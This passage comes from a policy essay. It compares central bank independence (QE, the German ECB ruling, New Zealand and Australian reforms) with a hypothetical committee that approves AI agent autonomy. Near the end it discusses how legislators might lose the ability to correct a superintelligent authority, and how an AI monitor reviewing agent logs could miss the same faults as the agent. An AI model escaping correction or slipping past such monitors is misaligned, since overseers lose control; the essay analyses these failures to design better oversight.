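The Bank wrote the 2012 paper after MPs asked it to explain its policy to the groups that felt harmed by it. The Bank estimated that the purchases had raised household wealth by just over £600 billion, or about £10,000 a person if spread evenly. But ownership was very unequal. In a 2011 survey, the median household had about £1,500 of savings and investments outside pensions, while the top 5% had £175,000 on average and held 40% of the total. If all of these assets had risen by 10%, the median household would have gained £150 and the average household in the top 5% £17,500. The real gap was probably wider, because people with small savings mostly keep them in bank deposits, which do not rise in price.

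Between September 2008 and April 2012, lower interest rates also cost depositors about £70 billion and saved borrowers about £100 billion. The Bank attributed the depositors' losses mainly to its cuts in Bank Rate rather than to QE.

QE's effect on a pension fund depended on how well funded it was. Lower long-term interest rates raise the present value of the pensions a fund has promised, while higher asset prices raise the value of what it owns. In one of the Bank's examples, a fund had £70 million of assets in 2007 to cover £100 million of promises. QE alone added £12.6 million to its shortfall, because its assets and promises grew by similar percentages but its assets were smaller to begin with. The Bank expected employers and future employees to bear that cost, rather than people about to retire.

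The Bank's main defence was that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, since growth would have been slower and more people would have lost their jobs. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Bank should have done nothing, but it doesn't show that the purchases were the fairest way to help.

*The distributional impact of monetary policy easing in the UK*, a later Bank staff paper by Bunn, Pugh and Yeates, used household surveys to study the effects up to 2014. According to the campaign group Positive Money, the paper put the gain in wealth at £350,000 for the richest tenth of households and £3,000 for the poorest tenth. The poorest gained more in percentage terms because they had started with almost nothing, so by these estimates the gap widened in pounds but narrowed as a ratio. Even with better data, someone would still have to decide which measure matters.

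QE also affected taxpayers. The Bank pays Bank Rate on the reserves it created and collects interest on the gilts it bought. Suppose £895 billion of gilts yield 2% a year. With Bank Rate at 0.5%, the Bank makes about £13 billion a year. With Bank Rate at 4%, it loses about £18 billion. The Treasury had promised to cover any losses, so when the Bank raised interest rates to fight inflation after the pandemic, the public paid. Chancellors had agreed to this arrangement and to the maximum size of the programme, which gave elected politicians some say. They also had a reason to agree, since QE lowered the government's borrowing costs. Lastra cites Adair Turner, a former financial regulator, who told a House of Lords committee that QE made large government deficits easier to run.

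### The case against the central banks

In *Do Central Banks Serve the People?* (2018), Peter Dietsch, François Claveau and Clément Fontan argue that central banks ignored foreseeable harm. Their summary of the book in Justice Everywhere, *Why central banks must change before the next crisis hits*, compares a central bank to a doctor, whom patients expect to consider a drug's side effects before prescribing it. They say that most of the new money went into existing houses and shares, which favoured their owners, and that central banks never seriously considered alternatives such as giving money directly to the public.

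Shared equally, £325 billion would have come to about £5,000 for every person in Britain. This comparison is slightly too favourable to QE's critics, because the Bank gets gilts in return for the money it spends on QE and would get nothing in return for a handout. A smaller handout might have been enough, though, since poorer people tend to spend more of any extra money. But a handout would have been even more obviously political, because somebody would have had to decide whether children and millionaires should get the same amount as everyone else. The alternative makes QE look less inevitable, but it doesn't follow that central bankers should choose between the two.

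*Central Banking and Inequality* (Dietsch, Fontan and Claveau, 2016) reports that central banks usually reply that inequality falls outside their mandate. The book counters that they have let the danger of a financial collapse override price stability, so they can't claim that only price stability ever counts. This is a fair point about consistency, but a central bank that decided for itself how much inequality to accept in exchange for lower unemployment would stray even further from the division of labour between legislators and experts. A legislature could add inequality to the mandate, a reform the book lists as possible but doesn't endorse.

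The book also criticizes central banks for becoming dependent on financial markets. They need commercial banks to pass their policies on to borrowers, so they hesitate to regulate those banks strictly, and investors take bigger risks because they expect a rescue. Its other criticism is that central bankers both run monetary policy and are the leading authorities on whether it works. Nearly half of the articles in the top two journals of monetary economics had at least one author employed by a central bank. A legislature that wants to make the value choices itself has to know which choices those are, but most of the people who could identify them work for the institution it is trying to limit.

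### Gaps in the mandate

Van 't Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that central bankers have always made political choices, by which he means moral choices on important and contested matters of public policy. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to go above target. The Bank estimated that raising interest rates enough to bring inflation back to target would put 250,000 more people out of work, so it let inflation rise. Everyone who bought imported food paid a little more so that a smaller number of people could keep their jobs. The 2% target did not determine this choice, though many voters might have made the same one.

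The European Central Bank's mandate leaves more choices open. Its secondary duty is to support the Union's economic policies, in service of objectives that in theory include peace, sustainable development and linguistic diversity. When the bank expanded its purchases to company bonds, the national central banks making the purchases bought the debt of oil and gas firms, car makers, the airline Ryanair and a gambling company, but none from sustainable energy producers. The goal of price stability does not determine which industries should get cheaper credit.

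De Boer and van 't Klooster call such cases authorization gaps, meaning choices with far-reaching consequences on which the mandate gives almost no guidance.

Van 't Klooster rejects the economist Paul Samuelson's 1964 argument that elected governments must be able to reverse what unelected experts decide. Applied consistently, that argument would also rule out independent competition authorities and stop voters from choosing to delegate. He thinks a government may hand over a political choice if it can show that better policy makes up for the control it gives up. He doubts that anyone can still show this for central banks as they stand, because their new tools can favour particular countries and firms, and central bankers have no special skill in deciding which to favour, but he does not conclude that politicians should take monetary policy back.

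### The German ruling of May 2020

In 2020 German judges tried to make the European Central Bank consider who gained and who lost from its bond purchases. The bank and the euro area's national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds. On 5 May the Federal Constitutional Court announced in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) that the purchase programme exceeded the bank's powers, because the bank had not shown that it had weighed the economic side effects against its inflation target.

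The judges listed some of those side effects. Savers had suffered considerable losses, cheap credit was keeping unviable companies alive, and governments could borrow on much better terms. Shareholders, tenants and property owners were all affected at least indirectly. The judges objected that the bank had not set out a comparison of the harm and the benefits. They did not rule that the harm was greater, or find that the purchases illegally financed governments.

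The ruling caused a crisis mainly because the German judges refused to follow the European Union's Court of Justice, which had approved the purchases in December 2018. They called that court's reasoning incomprehensible. Some legal scholars described this as a "declaration of war" on the primacy of EU law, according to Bloomberg's *EU Makes Peace With Germany After Top Court Attacked Bloc's Law*.

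Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had to stop taking part in the purchases within three months unless the European Central Bank (ECB) produced a proper assessment. The ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits in early June and concluded that the purchases had helped growth and inflation. The Bundesbank then passed documents to the German government, including classified ones that members of parliament could read in a secret records office. On 2 July parliament declared the assessment sufficient, and the Bundesbank kept buying. Some of the people who had brought the case wanted the court to demand more, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) reports that the judges turned them down, partly because the government and parliament had wide discretion over how to comply.

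The European Commission began legal action against Germany in June 2021 and dropped it in December, after Germany formally recognized that the Court of Justice's decisions are final and promised to use every means it had to prevent another such ruling by its own court. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, calls the German government's reply "a complete disavowal" of that court's judgment.

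De Boer and van 't Klooster think courts can't solve this problem. If judges accept whatever the central bank decides, the gap in the mandate remains. If they overrule it, they make the political choice themselves, and nobody elected them either. The remedy the German judges ordered also left a value choice to unelected officials, who had to decide whether slightly higher inflation was worth the losses to savers. They at least had to put their decision in writing, but the public could not read all of it.

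### Side effects and how governments can offset them

Defenders of central banks reply that every policy has side effects. A new railway raises some house prices and lowers others, but that doesn't mean its engineers are running housing policy. The gains and losses from interest rate changes also tend to even out, because savers lose when rates fall and gain when they rise. The Bank of England made this argument in 2012, but accepted that rates had been so low for so long that some groups had borne more than the usual burden.

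Their other reply is that elected governments can offset the effects. If QE makes shareholders richer, parliament can tax shareholders and spend the money on people who own nothing. The central bank can then concentrate on inflation and leave fairness to politicians, who have much better tools for it.

This is a good reply where the harm is financial and a government is able and willing to act. Governments often do little. A shareholder who gains £20,000 and pays 20% tax on that gain when selling the shares still keeps £16,000. Taking more requires a new law, and the people who would pay have plenty of money to spend on opposing it. The euro area has no single government that could pass one. So the reply justifies moderate side effects better than very large ones.

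Tucker's fifth criterion for delegation is that a body insulated from politics should not have to make "big choices" about who gains and loses or about society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. The word "big" means that ordinary side effects are acceptable. Money and Banking applies the criterion to the Federal Reserve and recommends clear limits on unconventional tools, with tighter limits on the tools that redistribute the most wealth. Tucker thinks Congress delegated too much when it created an independent consumer finance regulator, whose work sharply divides the American parties.

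QE strains the part of the criterion about gains and losses. Some approvals of AI autonomy would strain all of it.

### An agent that decides welfare claims

Suppose a million people a year claim a disability benefit worth £6,000 a year, and 600,000 of them are entitled to it (all figures here are invented). A ministry asks the hypothetical approval committee to let an AI agent decide the claims on the audit rung, where the agent acts at once and people check a sample of its decisions afterwards. The ministry's supplier has built two versions of the agent.

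| Who decides | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Strict agent | 42,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| Generous agent | 12,000 | 38,000 | 50,000 |

Both agents make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, so a committee that looked only at accuracy could approve either. But the strict agent would wrongly refuse 12,000 more disabled people than the caseworkers do. It would also save the government £204 million a year in benefits, while the generous one would cost an extra £156 million. Choosing between them means deciding how many wrongful payments to accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, which is the kind of question parties fight elections over.

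The ministry might also cut 9,000 caseworkers to 1,000. Defenders of central banks would point out that Parliament could compensate those who lost their jobs. People who lost their benefit by mistake would be harder to compensate, because nobody would know who most of them were. If the agent did worst on claims from people with mental illness, who may struggle to fill in forms or appeal, the overall error rate would not show it.

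The approval would also change who controls the system. A minister who wants fewer successful claims currently needs the cooperation of thousands of caseworkers, and some of them will object, talk to journalists or keep applying the law as they understand it. With an agent, the minister would only need to have its instructions changed, and the new instructions would apply to every claim by the next morning.

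Australia had a version of this problem with software much simpler than AI. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back from those whose reported fortnightly earnings did not match. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand. People with irregular work often received demands for money they did not owe. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

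### A company whose research needs no sign-off

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 researchers wants its agents to choose experiments, run them and train the next model without anyone approving the steps. Far fewer people would lose their jobs than in the welfare example, but the shift in power could be much larger.

A chief executive who needs 1,000 researchers has to keep most of them willing to work. They can refuse a project they think is dangerous, resign, or warn the public. If AI agents do the research, the chief executive needs only computing power and a few people to maintain it. If the agents work much faster than people, the company might also get years ahead of its rivals. The government could come to depend on it for defence or medicine, and would then find the company hard to regulate.

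The company's owners would keep most of the profit, while the public, including people in countries that had no say, would bear most of the risk of a dangerous model. Allowing every company to do the same would avoid favouring one of them, but would still move power from the rest of society to the AI industry.

The hypothetical committee's mandate does not cover any of this. Its legal limit is on accidents that kill more than 100 people, and a company becoming too powerful to regulate is not an accident. Members who were worried about it could say, as central banks say of inequality, that it was somebody else's job. Or they could refuse the application by stretching the meaning of "accident", but then they would be writing their own mandate. Taxes and transfers, the usual remedy, might not work afterwards either, since a company with that much influence could resist the tax.

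### How much risk, and for whom

Even a committee that considered only accidents would depend on a value choice about how much risk to tolerate. Suppose an agent for hospitals would save 50 lives a year but add a one in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths a year against 50 lives saved, so on a simple count the country should accept the agent. But the people who die might never have used the hospitals that benefit. Some voters also think one disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths, because it can destroy a whole town, while others think every death counts the same. Engineers can estimate the chance of failure, but they have no special authority on whether the country should accept that risk.

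In the hypothetical law, the legislature settles this by setting a ceiling of one in 10,000 a year. But the ceiling applies to all the approved steps together, so the committee still has to decide who gets to use it. One in 10,000 is the same as 100 in a million. Suppose three applications arrive:

| Application | Added risk, per million per year |
|---|---|
| Agents that run power grids | 60 |
| Agents that prescribe drugs in rural hospitals | 50 |
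| Agents that do AI research | 40 |

If the risks simply add up, the committee can approve the research agents together with either of the others, but it cannot approve both the grids and the hospitals. It must decide whether electricity customers or rural patients should wait. This is like dividing up a public budget. Rate-setters never have to do this, because one borrower's use of a low interest rate doesn't leave less of it for others.

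The legislature could take back some of this choice by giving each field its own ceiling. It would also need to limit the risk to any one person, as American nuclear regulators do for people who live near a plant. Otherwise the committee could stay within the national ceiling by concentrating the risk in one region.

### Reserving fields for the legislature

Supporters of an approval committee can reply that the statute could settle the value choices in advance. The legislature would keep decisions about some fields, such as welfare, policing, weapons and AI research, and leave the rest to the committee. Countries already divide economic policy in a similar way, since nearly all of them leave taxes to elected politicians even where the central bank is independent.

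An agent can affect a reserved field without formally making decisions in it. For example, an agent that sorts welfare claims by urgency does not approve or refuse any of them, but it determines who waits three months for money. If the committee ruled on whether sorting counts as deciding, it would be setting the limits of its own power. Sending every doubtful case to the legislature would be safer, because the committee could not then gain power from an unclear law.

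Small permissions can also add up to a large change. Suppose the committee approves 200 office agents over three years, and each replaces 5,000 people. No single vote looks like a big choice about who gains and who loses, but together the agents eliminate a million jobs. The statute could require a legislative vote once estimated losses passed a set figure, such as 100,000 jobs in a year. The estimate would be rough, because nobody can be sure how many of those jobs would have disappeared anyway.

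Legislators also cannot foresee everything. The Parliament that passed the Bank of England Act in 1998 was not planning for the Bank to buy £895 billion of bonds, and AI changes faster than monetary policy. If the list of fields expired, perhaps every two years, legislators would have to look at it again. If they could not agree on a new list, the committee would approve nothing further and people would keep signing off. That default favours caution, and anyone the new agents would have helped would lose out, but legislators would have chosen it openly.

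The most serious problem is that reserving the most political decisions for politicians would return them to the people the committee was meant to restrain. A government that approves the strict welfare agent saves £204 million a year immediately, but the agent's wrongful refusals may take years to come to light. With AI research, ministers would face pressure from rich companies and from fear of foreign rivals. The need for credible commitment is a reason to insulate these decisions from politicians, but Tucker's fifth criterion is a reason not to.

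Requiring approval from both parliament and the committee would ease the conflict. Parliament could permit welfare agents provided that they wrongly refuse no more than 2% of valid claims and that a person reviews any refusal within two weeks if the claimant asks. The committee would then test each agent against those conditions. The generous agent would just meet the limit on refusals, since it turns down 12,000 of 600,000 valid claims. The strict one turns down 7% and would fail. Parliament would have decided how to treat claimants, and an impatient minister could not skip the test. The conditions would have to apply to the job rather than to a particular model, because legislators could not vote again every time a company released a new model.

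### Steps that remain technical

Some steps toward AI autonomy raise few questions of value. If a company lets an agent pay its invoices unless a clerk objects, the company gets the savings and bears the loss when the agent pays a fraudster. A few clerks may lose their jobs, but hardly anyone outside the company is at risk. Because the risk to outsiders is so small, the decision is technical and hardly needs a national committee.

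A committee would be more useful where outsiders bear the risk but nearly everyone agrees on the goal, such as preventing aircraft collisions, keeping drinking water clean or maintaining the electricity supply. Regulators in these fields already have standards for how often human-run systems may fail, so the committee could ask whether an agent does at least as well, a question experts could answer mostly with evidence.

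Even running a power grid involves choices about who loses. In a severe shortage, an agent has to cut off some neighbourhoods to keep power on in the rest. An agent built to minimize economic damage might keep choosing the same poor district because it has few businesses. Elected politicians could set the order of the cuts in advance, with hospitals last and the other districts taking turns. The committee could then test whether the agent follows that order.

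## How an insulated body answers to the public

Voters don't elect central bankers, but their decisions can put people out of work or raise their mortgage payments. Central banks have therefore had to find other ways to justify their power to the public. An approval committee for AI would have to do the same, with fewer visible successes to cite.

### Participation, procedure and results

A public body is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions, including the ones they dislike. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, usually through voting, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open procedure.

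British monetary policy draws on all of these. Voters elect the Parliament that made price stability the goal, the Bank of England publishes its votes and reasons, and inflation has usually been fairly close to the target.

One source of legitimacy can't easily replace another. Scharpf argued that the European Union's legitimacy depends almost entirely on its results, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that such legitimacy becomes fragile when people dispute those results. For example, a regular survey asks people whether they are satisfied with how the Bank of England sets interest rates to control inflation. Before the pandemic, the satisfied outnumbered the dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023, after two years of high inflation, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 21 points, according to the House of Lords Economic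 Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). The Bank had published its votes and minutes throughout, so an open procedure did little to protect its reputation.

The public would see the delays an approval committee caused but not most of its successes, because those would be accidents it prevented. To answer to the public, the committee would therefore have to rely more on participation and procedure than a central bank does.

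### Who answers for what

Tucker wants experts to answer for their decisions and legislators to answer for the law itself. He told the Lords inquiry that the Bank's mission is to be "steward of the regimes bestowed upon it by Parliament".

Suppose an approved agent that manages hospital drug orders fails and kills 120 patients. The committee would have to show that the evidence had justified its approval. Legislators would have to explain why they had accepted a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, and say whether they still wanted a committee to make these decisions. If the committee had judged the evidence well and been unlucky, blaming its members would let the legislators avoid those questions.

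Lastra argues that a law granting independence gives a central bank some formal legitimacy, because the legislature can pass another law to revoke that independence. This legitimacy helps only if voters know whom to hold responsible. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, complains that Australian politicians emphasize their central bank's independence, so the public blames the bank for painful interest rates even though the government has long had the power to overrule it. An AI approval committee would let politicians avoid blame in the same way.

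Tucker's test is whether legislators can explain to the public what they have delegated. A legislator could say, "Nine experts decide which AI systems can act alone, and they must keep the yearly chance of a disaster below one in 10,000." Few legislators could explain a law that required an average score of 85 on a set of alignment tests.

A legislated limit on the chance of disaster is harder to defend than a 2% inflation target, because a voter may ask why the limit isn't zero, and the politician would then have to say how many deaths are acceptable. Legislators unwilling to answer would probably write a vague law, leaving that decision to the committee.

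### New Zealand changes the goal twice

New Zealand is an example of legislators taking responsibility for a central bank's goal. In 2018 a Labour-led government added a second goal, maximum sustainable employment, to price stability and did not rank the two. Indian Newslink's *Reserve Bank remit change triggers realignment of goals* reports that the bank's instructions described this level of employment as not directly measurable.

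The National and ACT parties campaigned on removing the Reserve Bank's employment goal, won the 2023 election with a third party's support, and made the removal their government's first law. Parliament began debating the bill on Tuesday 12 December and passed it the next day, according to RNZ's *Reserve Bank dual mandate repeal passes through Parliament* (2023). A notice in the New Zealand Gazette (2023) shows that the finance minister had already issued the bank's new instructions on the Tuesday.

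New Zealand's government called the 2018 addition of an employment goal "a mistake" and argued that two unranked goals made policy errors more likely (Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation*). Opposition parties called the repeal pointless. There isn't much evidence that the employment goal did harm. New Zealand's inflation peaked at 7.3% in 2022, but Britain's reached 11.1% under a law that puts price stability first.

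The repeal also changed less than either side implied. The inflation target stayed at 1 to 3%. The minister added employment to a list of things the bank should avoid destabilizing unnecessarily, and the bank still monitors the labour market, according to its reply to an information request on the website FYI.

The episode is still a good example of legislators' accountability. Parties disagreed about the goal, put the question to voters and changed the law, and the officials stayed in their jobs and followed the new law. The weakness was the two-day debate, which left the public little time to comment.

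That speed would be more dangerous with AI. A new government could raise the risk ceiling from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 within a week of taking office, perhaps after heavy lobbying. The next government could restore the old ceiling, but by then hospitals and power companies might have dismissed the staff they would need if the new agents were withdrawn. A better law would let legislators lower the ceiling immediately but delay any increase by, say, six months. Kydland and Prescott wanted a similar delay for monetary rules.

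### The Lords' criticism

In Britain the goal has changed more quietly. With Lastra as its specialist adviser, the Lords committee reviewed the Bank of England's first 25 years of independence. It strongly supported independence but warned of a "democratic deficit", because the Bank's responsibilities had grown faster than Parliament's scrutiny of them.

Much of that growth came through the chancellor's annual remit letters, which list matters the Bank should consider, such as climate change. Tucker told the inquiry that important changes had built up "with hardly any public discussion of them". David Aikman, an economist who had researched the letters, agreed that Parliament had paid them too little attention. Andrew Griffith, a Treasury minister, replied that the letters were public and that MPs could question the chancellor about them at any time. Both sides could be right if MPs had the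 opportunity but did not use it.

The committee also criticized how the Treasury fills senior posts at the Bank and how the Bank evaluates its own performance. The Treasury leads appointments to the rate-setting committee, and three of the four deputy governors had worked at the Treasury. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office is inside the Bank and draws its staff from it. The economist Jagjit Chadha thought this was too much like the Bank "marking their own homework". Howard Davies, a former deputy governor, could not recall seeing anything the office had produced.

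The Lords recommended that the chancellor publish each remit letter in draft and present the final version to both houses. They also wanted Parliament, helped by expert staff, to review the Bank's remit and performance every five years, but not its individual rate decisions. Martin Wolf, an economic commentator, had warned them that an official body constantly assessing the Bank's forecasts would cause confusion, which an occasional review would mostly avoid.

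Both recommendations would suit an approval committee, but five years would be too long between reviews. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in a year and about 100,000-fold in five. An annual review would be safer. The reviewers should work for the legislature, not the committee, and should check how many of the committee's members and senior staff came from the companies it regulates.

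### Letters, minutes, hearings and terms

The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. The letter has to say how long the rate-setters expect to take to bring inflation back. The rule's main strength is that the governor can't choose when to explain, because another body's statistics trigger the letter. The rule also applies when inflation is too low, which the governor had to explain in 2015.

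The letter carries no penalty, and it is unclear whether it changes any decisions. The Bank had been sending letters for more than a year when inflation peaked in October 2022. The letters did put the Bank's promises on record, so critics could later show how wrong its forecasts had been.

The approval committee could have to write a public letter after events that outsiders can check, such as a death, a failed emergency-stop drill, or a trial in which human reviewers missed more than 10% of planted harmful actions. A breach of its legal risk ceiling couldn't be the trigger, because nobody can observe one. The committee would have two weeks to publish what had gone wrong, which permissions it would change, and what result would show that the change had worked. It should also have to write a letter if it left an application undecided for six months, because excessive caution is also a failure.

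Published votes and minutes let outsiders hold individual members responsible, but they don't guarantee that members will disagree. Witnesses told the House of Lords that in 2020 and 2021 too few people at the Bank of England had questioned the shared view that high inflation would be temporary.

Publishing full transcripts of meetings can discourage argument. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's rate-setters learned that the public would see transcripts of their meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more. An approval committee could get most of the benefit of openness by publishing signed reasons for each vote within days and keeping the discussion private.

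Hearings have occasionally had serious consequences. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions the Bank of England's new rate-setters but cannot veto them. In March 2017 Charlotte Hogg resigned as a deputy governor after the committee criticized her for failing to disclose that her brother worked for Barclays, which the Bank supervises.

People disagree about how useful the routine hearings are. Ed Balls, who helped plan the 1997 reforms, told the Lords that parliamentary scrutiny of economic policy had become markedly more effective. Wolf did not think Parliament was producing detailed, credible analysis of the Bank's decisions. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), Lord Macpherson, a former head of the Treasury, says accountability can descend into "cheap point-scoring".

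Legislators' lack of expertise would be a bigger problem in overseeing an AI committee than a central bank. An MP who knows little economics can still ask why inflation is 5% when the target is 2%, but would struggle to ask a useful question about a flawed safety test. Without their own technical advisers, perhaps ten people with access to the committee's evidence, legislators would mostly have to rely on the committee's own assessment of its decisions.

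Long, staggered terms also give voters influence, but slowly. One of the approval committee's nine seats opens each year, so a new government needs five years to appoint a majority. Australian law limits rate-setters from outside the central bank and the civil service to terms of up to five years and a total of seven years (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

Nine-year terms have a particular drawback for AI, because an expert appointed in 2027 would still be voting on the systems of 2035. Six-year terms would keep the members' knowledge fresher, but a president could then appoint six of the nine members in four years, rather than four of them. Regular training and a good technical staff are probably a better remedy than shorter terms.

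### Australia's argument about the override

Australia has an unusually detailed procedure for ministers to override the central bank. If the treasurer and the bank's board disagree about policy, they must first try to agree. If they can't, the board sends the treasurer a statement of its view. The treasurer can then ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to order the bank to adopt the government's policy. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for that policy. Within 15 sitting days, both houses of Parliament must receive the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement.

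No government has used this power since the law passed in 1959, but Morris describes two threats to do so. Paul Keating says he threatened an override to make the bank raise interest rates. In 1982 John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the bank to release money that it required commercial banks to deposit, so that they could lend the money to home buyers. The outgoing governor warned of a "civil war" between the bank and the government. Howard persisted, raised the possibility of an override, and got his way.

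Morris thinks such threats are useful because they make both sides talk and compromise, but they can also give a government what it wants without the scrutiny that is meant to make overrides safe. Howard succeeded without issuing an order, so Parliament did not receive the documents that the law requires. A government has an obvious reason to want easier home loans before an election, and Australia held one the following March.

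An official review in 2023 recommended abolishing the Australian government's power to override the Reserve Bank. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* describes the debate that followed. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued that no government had ever used the power, that similar countries had nothing comparable, and that any such power should belong to Parliament rather than to ministers. An Australian Treasury official listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union as having no such power, but left out Britain, whose Treasury has one.

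Opponents of repealing the government's power to overrule the central bank included Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank. He expected governments to use the power only in extreme cases because the procedure was so politically demanding, and he warned that without the power a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. Richard Denniss, of the Australia Institute think tank, thought ministers might privately pressure board members instead. The economist Steven Hamilton pointed to the Great Depression, when the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more but the central bank refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no way to overrule it.

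The opposition first supported repealing the override, then changed its mind. According to AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, the Greens had wanted the government to use the override immediately to force interest rates down. The government eventually made a deal with the Greens that kept the override, and the final law, Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), left the procedure intact.

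Macfarlane and Denniss had the stronger case, because politicians will sometimes want to overrule experts and it is better that they do so in public. But the Greens' demand shows that the safety of the power to overrule experts depends on politicians being reluctant to use it.

An approval committee should have an override too, with different rules for suspending and granting permissions. Ministers could suspend a permission immediately, since a mistaken suspension usually causes delay and expense, and they can lift it later. They would need a vote in the legislature to grant a permission that the committee had refused, because companies might reorganize around the new agent before anyone could reverse the decision. Ministers should publish the documents on the same day, because fifteen sitting days can stretch over a couple of months, and dozens of companies could adopt the agent in that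 time. The committee should also have to publish any threat of an override, so that a minister couldn't do what Howard did.

### Secrets

The Bank of England can publish nearly everything that explains an interest rate decision, but an approval committee often couldn't be as open about its decisions. If it refused an agent because testers had found a way to make it attack hospital networks, publishing a full explanation would show criminals how to do the same. Companies would also object if the committee published test results that revealed how they had built their models.

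Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but it could also hide the committee's mistakes. Outsiders still can't tell whether the government's unexplained order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was justified.

The committee could always publish the vote, the permission it had granted or refused, the standard it had applied and whether the system had met it. A statement such as "The committee voted three to one that the agent failed the test for resisting misuse" would give an attacker little help. Companies would have to justify each passage they wanted to keep secret. A small group of legislators with security clearance could read the secret passages, as German members of parliament did with the European Central Bank's documents in 2020.

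Most of these secrets would also lose their value, because attackers gain much less from reading about a flaw once the company has fixed it or withdrawn the model. The law could require the committee to publish its full reasons after a year, except for any passage it voted to keep secret for longer. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, but by then almost nobody would be using the AI model.

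### Eight meetings a year

The Bank of England's rate-setters meet eight times a year to decide one main question, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. If five companies each released a model every six weeks, and each model ran agents in four regulated fields, a similar committee approving AI autonomy would face about 170 decisions a year, or one every one and a half working days. Its nine members could not study the evidence, argue about it and write reasons at that pace.

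The body's members would have to leave routine cases to staff. The members could vote on general conditions for each job, such as how often an agent that orders hospital drugs may get a dose wrong, and the staff would test each new model against those conditions. An updated model would drop one level of autonomy until it passed. The members themselves would rule on requests for a higher level, new kinds of work, and any model that behaved very differently from its predecessor.

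Having staff make most of the decisions would put more people between the voters and those decisions. Voters elect legislators, who appoint or approve the members, who supervise the staff. To preserve accountability, the staff should publish their decisions in the same form as the members do, and any two members should be able to call for a full vote on a staff decision. The legislature's advisers could also pick 20 staff decisions at random each year and repeat the work. That would catch carelessness better than a hearing, because the staff wouldn't know in advance which cases the advisers would check.

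### Rost's argument about cognitive parity

Letters, minutes and hearings hold an insulated body accountable only if their audience can judge what it is told. Rost, who runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of the governing and the governed. Nobody needed to state this assumption because it had always been true.

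Rost tests it with six requirements for anyone who holds public authority. For each one, the table gives the results for an existing institution and for a hypothetical superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human institution) with legal authority over a limited area.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Secret sentencing software in American courts: partly fails | Fails, and needs new political theory |
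| Accountability: it explains itself and can face penalties | Central banks: largely met | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Emergency powers, starting with Roman dictators: under strain | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: nobody has unchecked power to interfere | European Commission: partly met | Fails, and needs new political theory |
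| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels of government cannot | EU law-making: national parliaments can object but not block | Fails, though better design might help |
| Resilience: the system survives its failure | Financial regulation since 2008: improved, with gaps | Fails, though better design might help |

Central banks do well on accountability because they face several separate checks. If a bank explains itself badly in public, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. Legislators and their staff know enough to judge the answers.

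Rost argues that with a superintelligent system these checks would fail together. If legislators couldn't judge its work, they couldn't tell whether its published reasons were sound, whether its answers at a hearing were true, or whether it deserved a penalty. More hearings would not help, because legislators would still be unable to judge the answers.

Rost separates reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that nobody could follow. The maker of the American sentencing software kept it hidden as a trade secret, but an expert could have understood its simple statistical model. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no person could follow even with full access. Better tools for reading AI systems might solve the first problem but not the second.

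Rost's claim that oversight fails when the gap in ability is "radical" is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical when the overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for oversight to work. Rost answers a related charge, that the six requirements rig the outcome, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results. But that doesn't show how large a gap has to be before oversight breaks down, which a legislature would need to know.

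Legislators can judge central bankers without matching their expertise, because they can compare inflation with the target. Rost accepts that outcomes matter and suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge its results. AI approvals lack a clear outcome to check, which may be a more immediate problem than any difference in intelligence.

An approval committee would consist of nine people. They would know more about AI than most legislators, but only by about as much as central bankers know more than legislators about monetary policy. Rost's argument applies only to the extent that the committee has to rely on AI to judge AI.

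Suppose a committee deciding whether to approve an AI agent's autonomy has to review a trial log of ten million actions. If 100 staff each read 200 entries a day, they would need 500 working days, or about two years, and the company would have replaced the model long before they finished. So the staff would use an AI monitor to pick out suspicious actions. If the monitor missed the same kind of problem as the agent, the committee would repeat the monitor's mistake in its published reasons and its answers to legislators, and people at the hearing would probably not notice.

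### When to let AI judge AI

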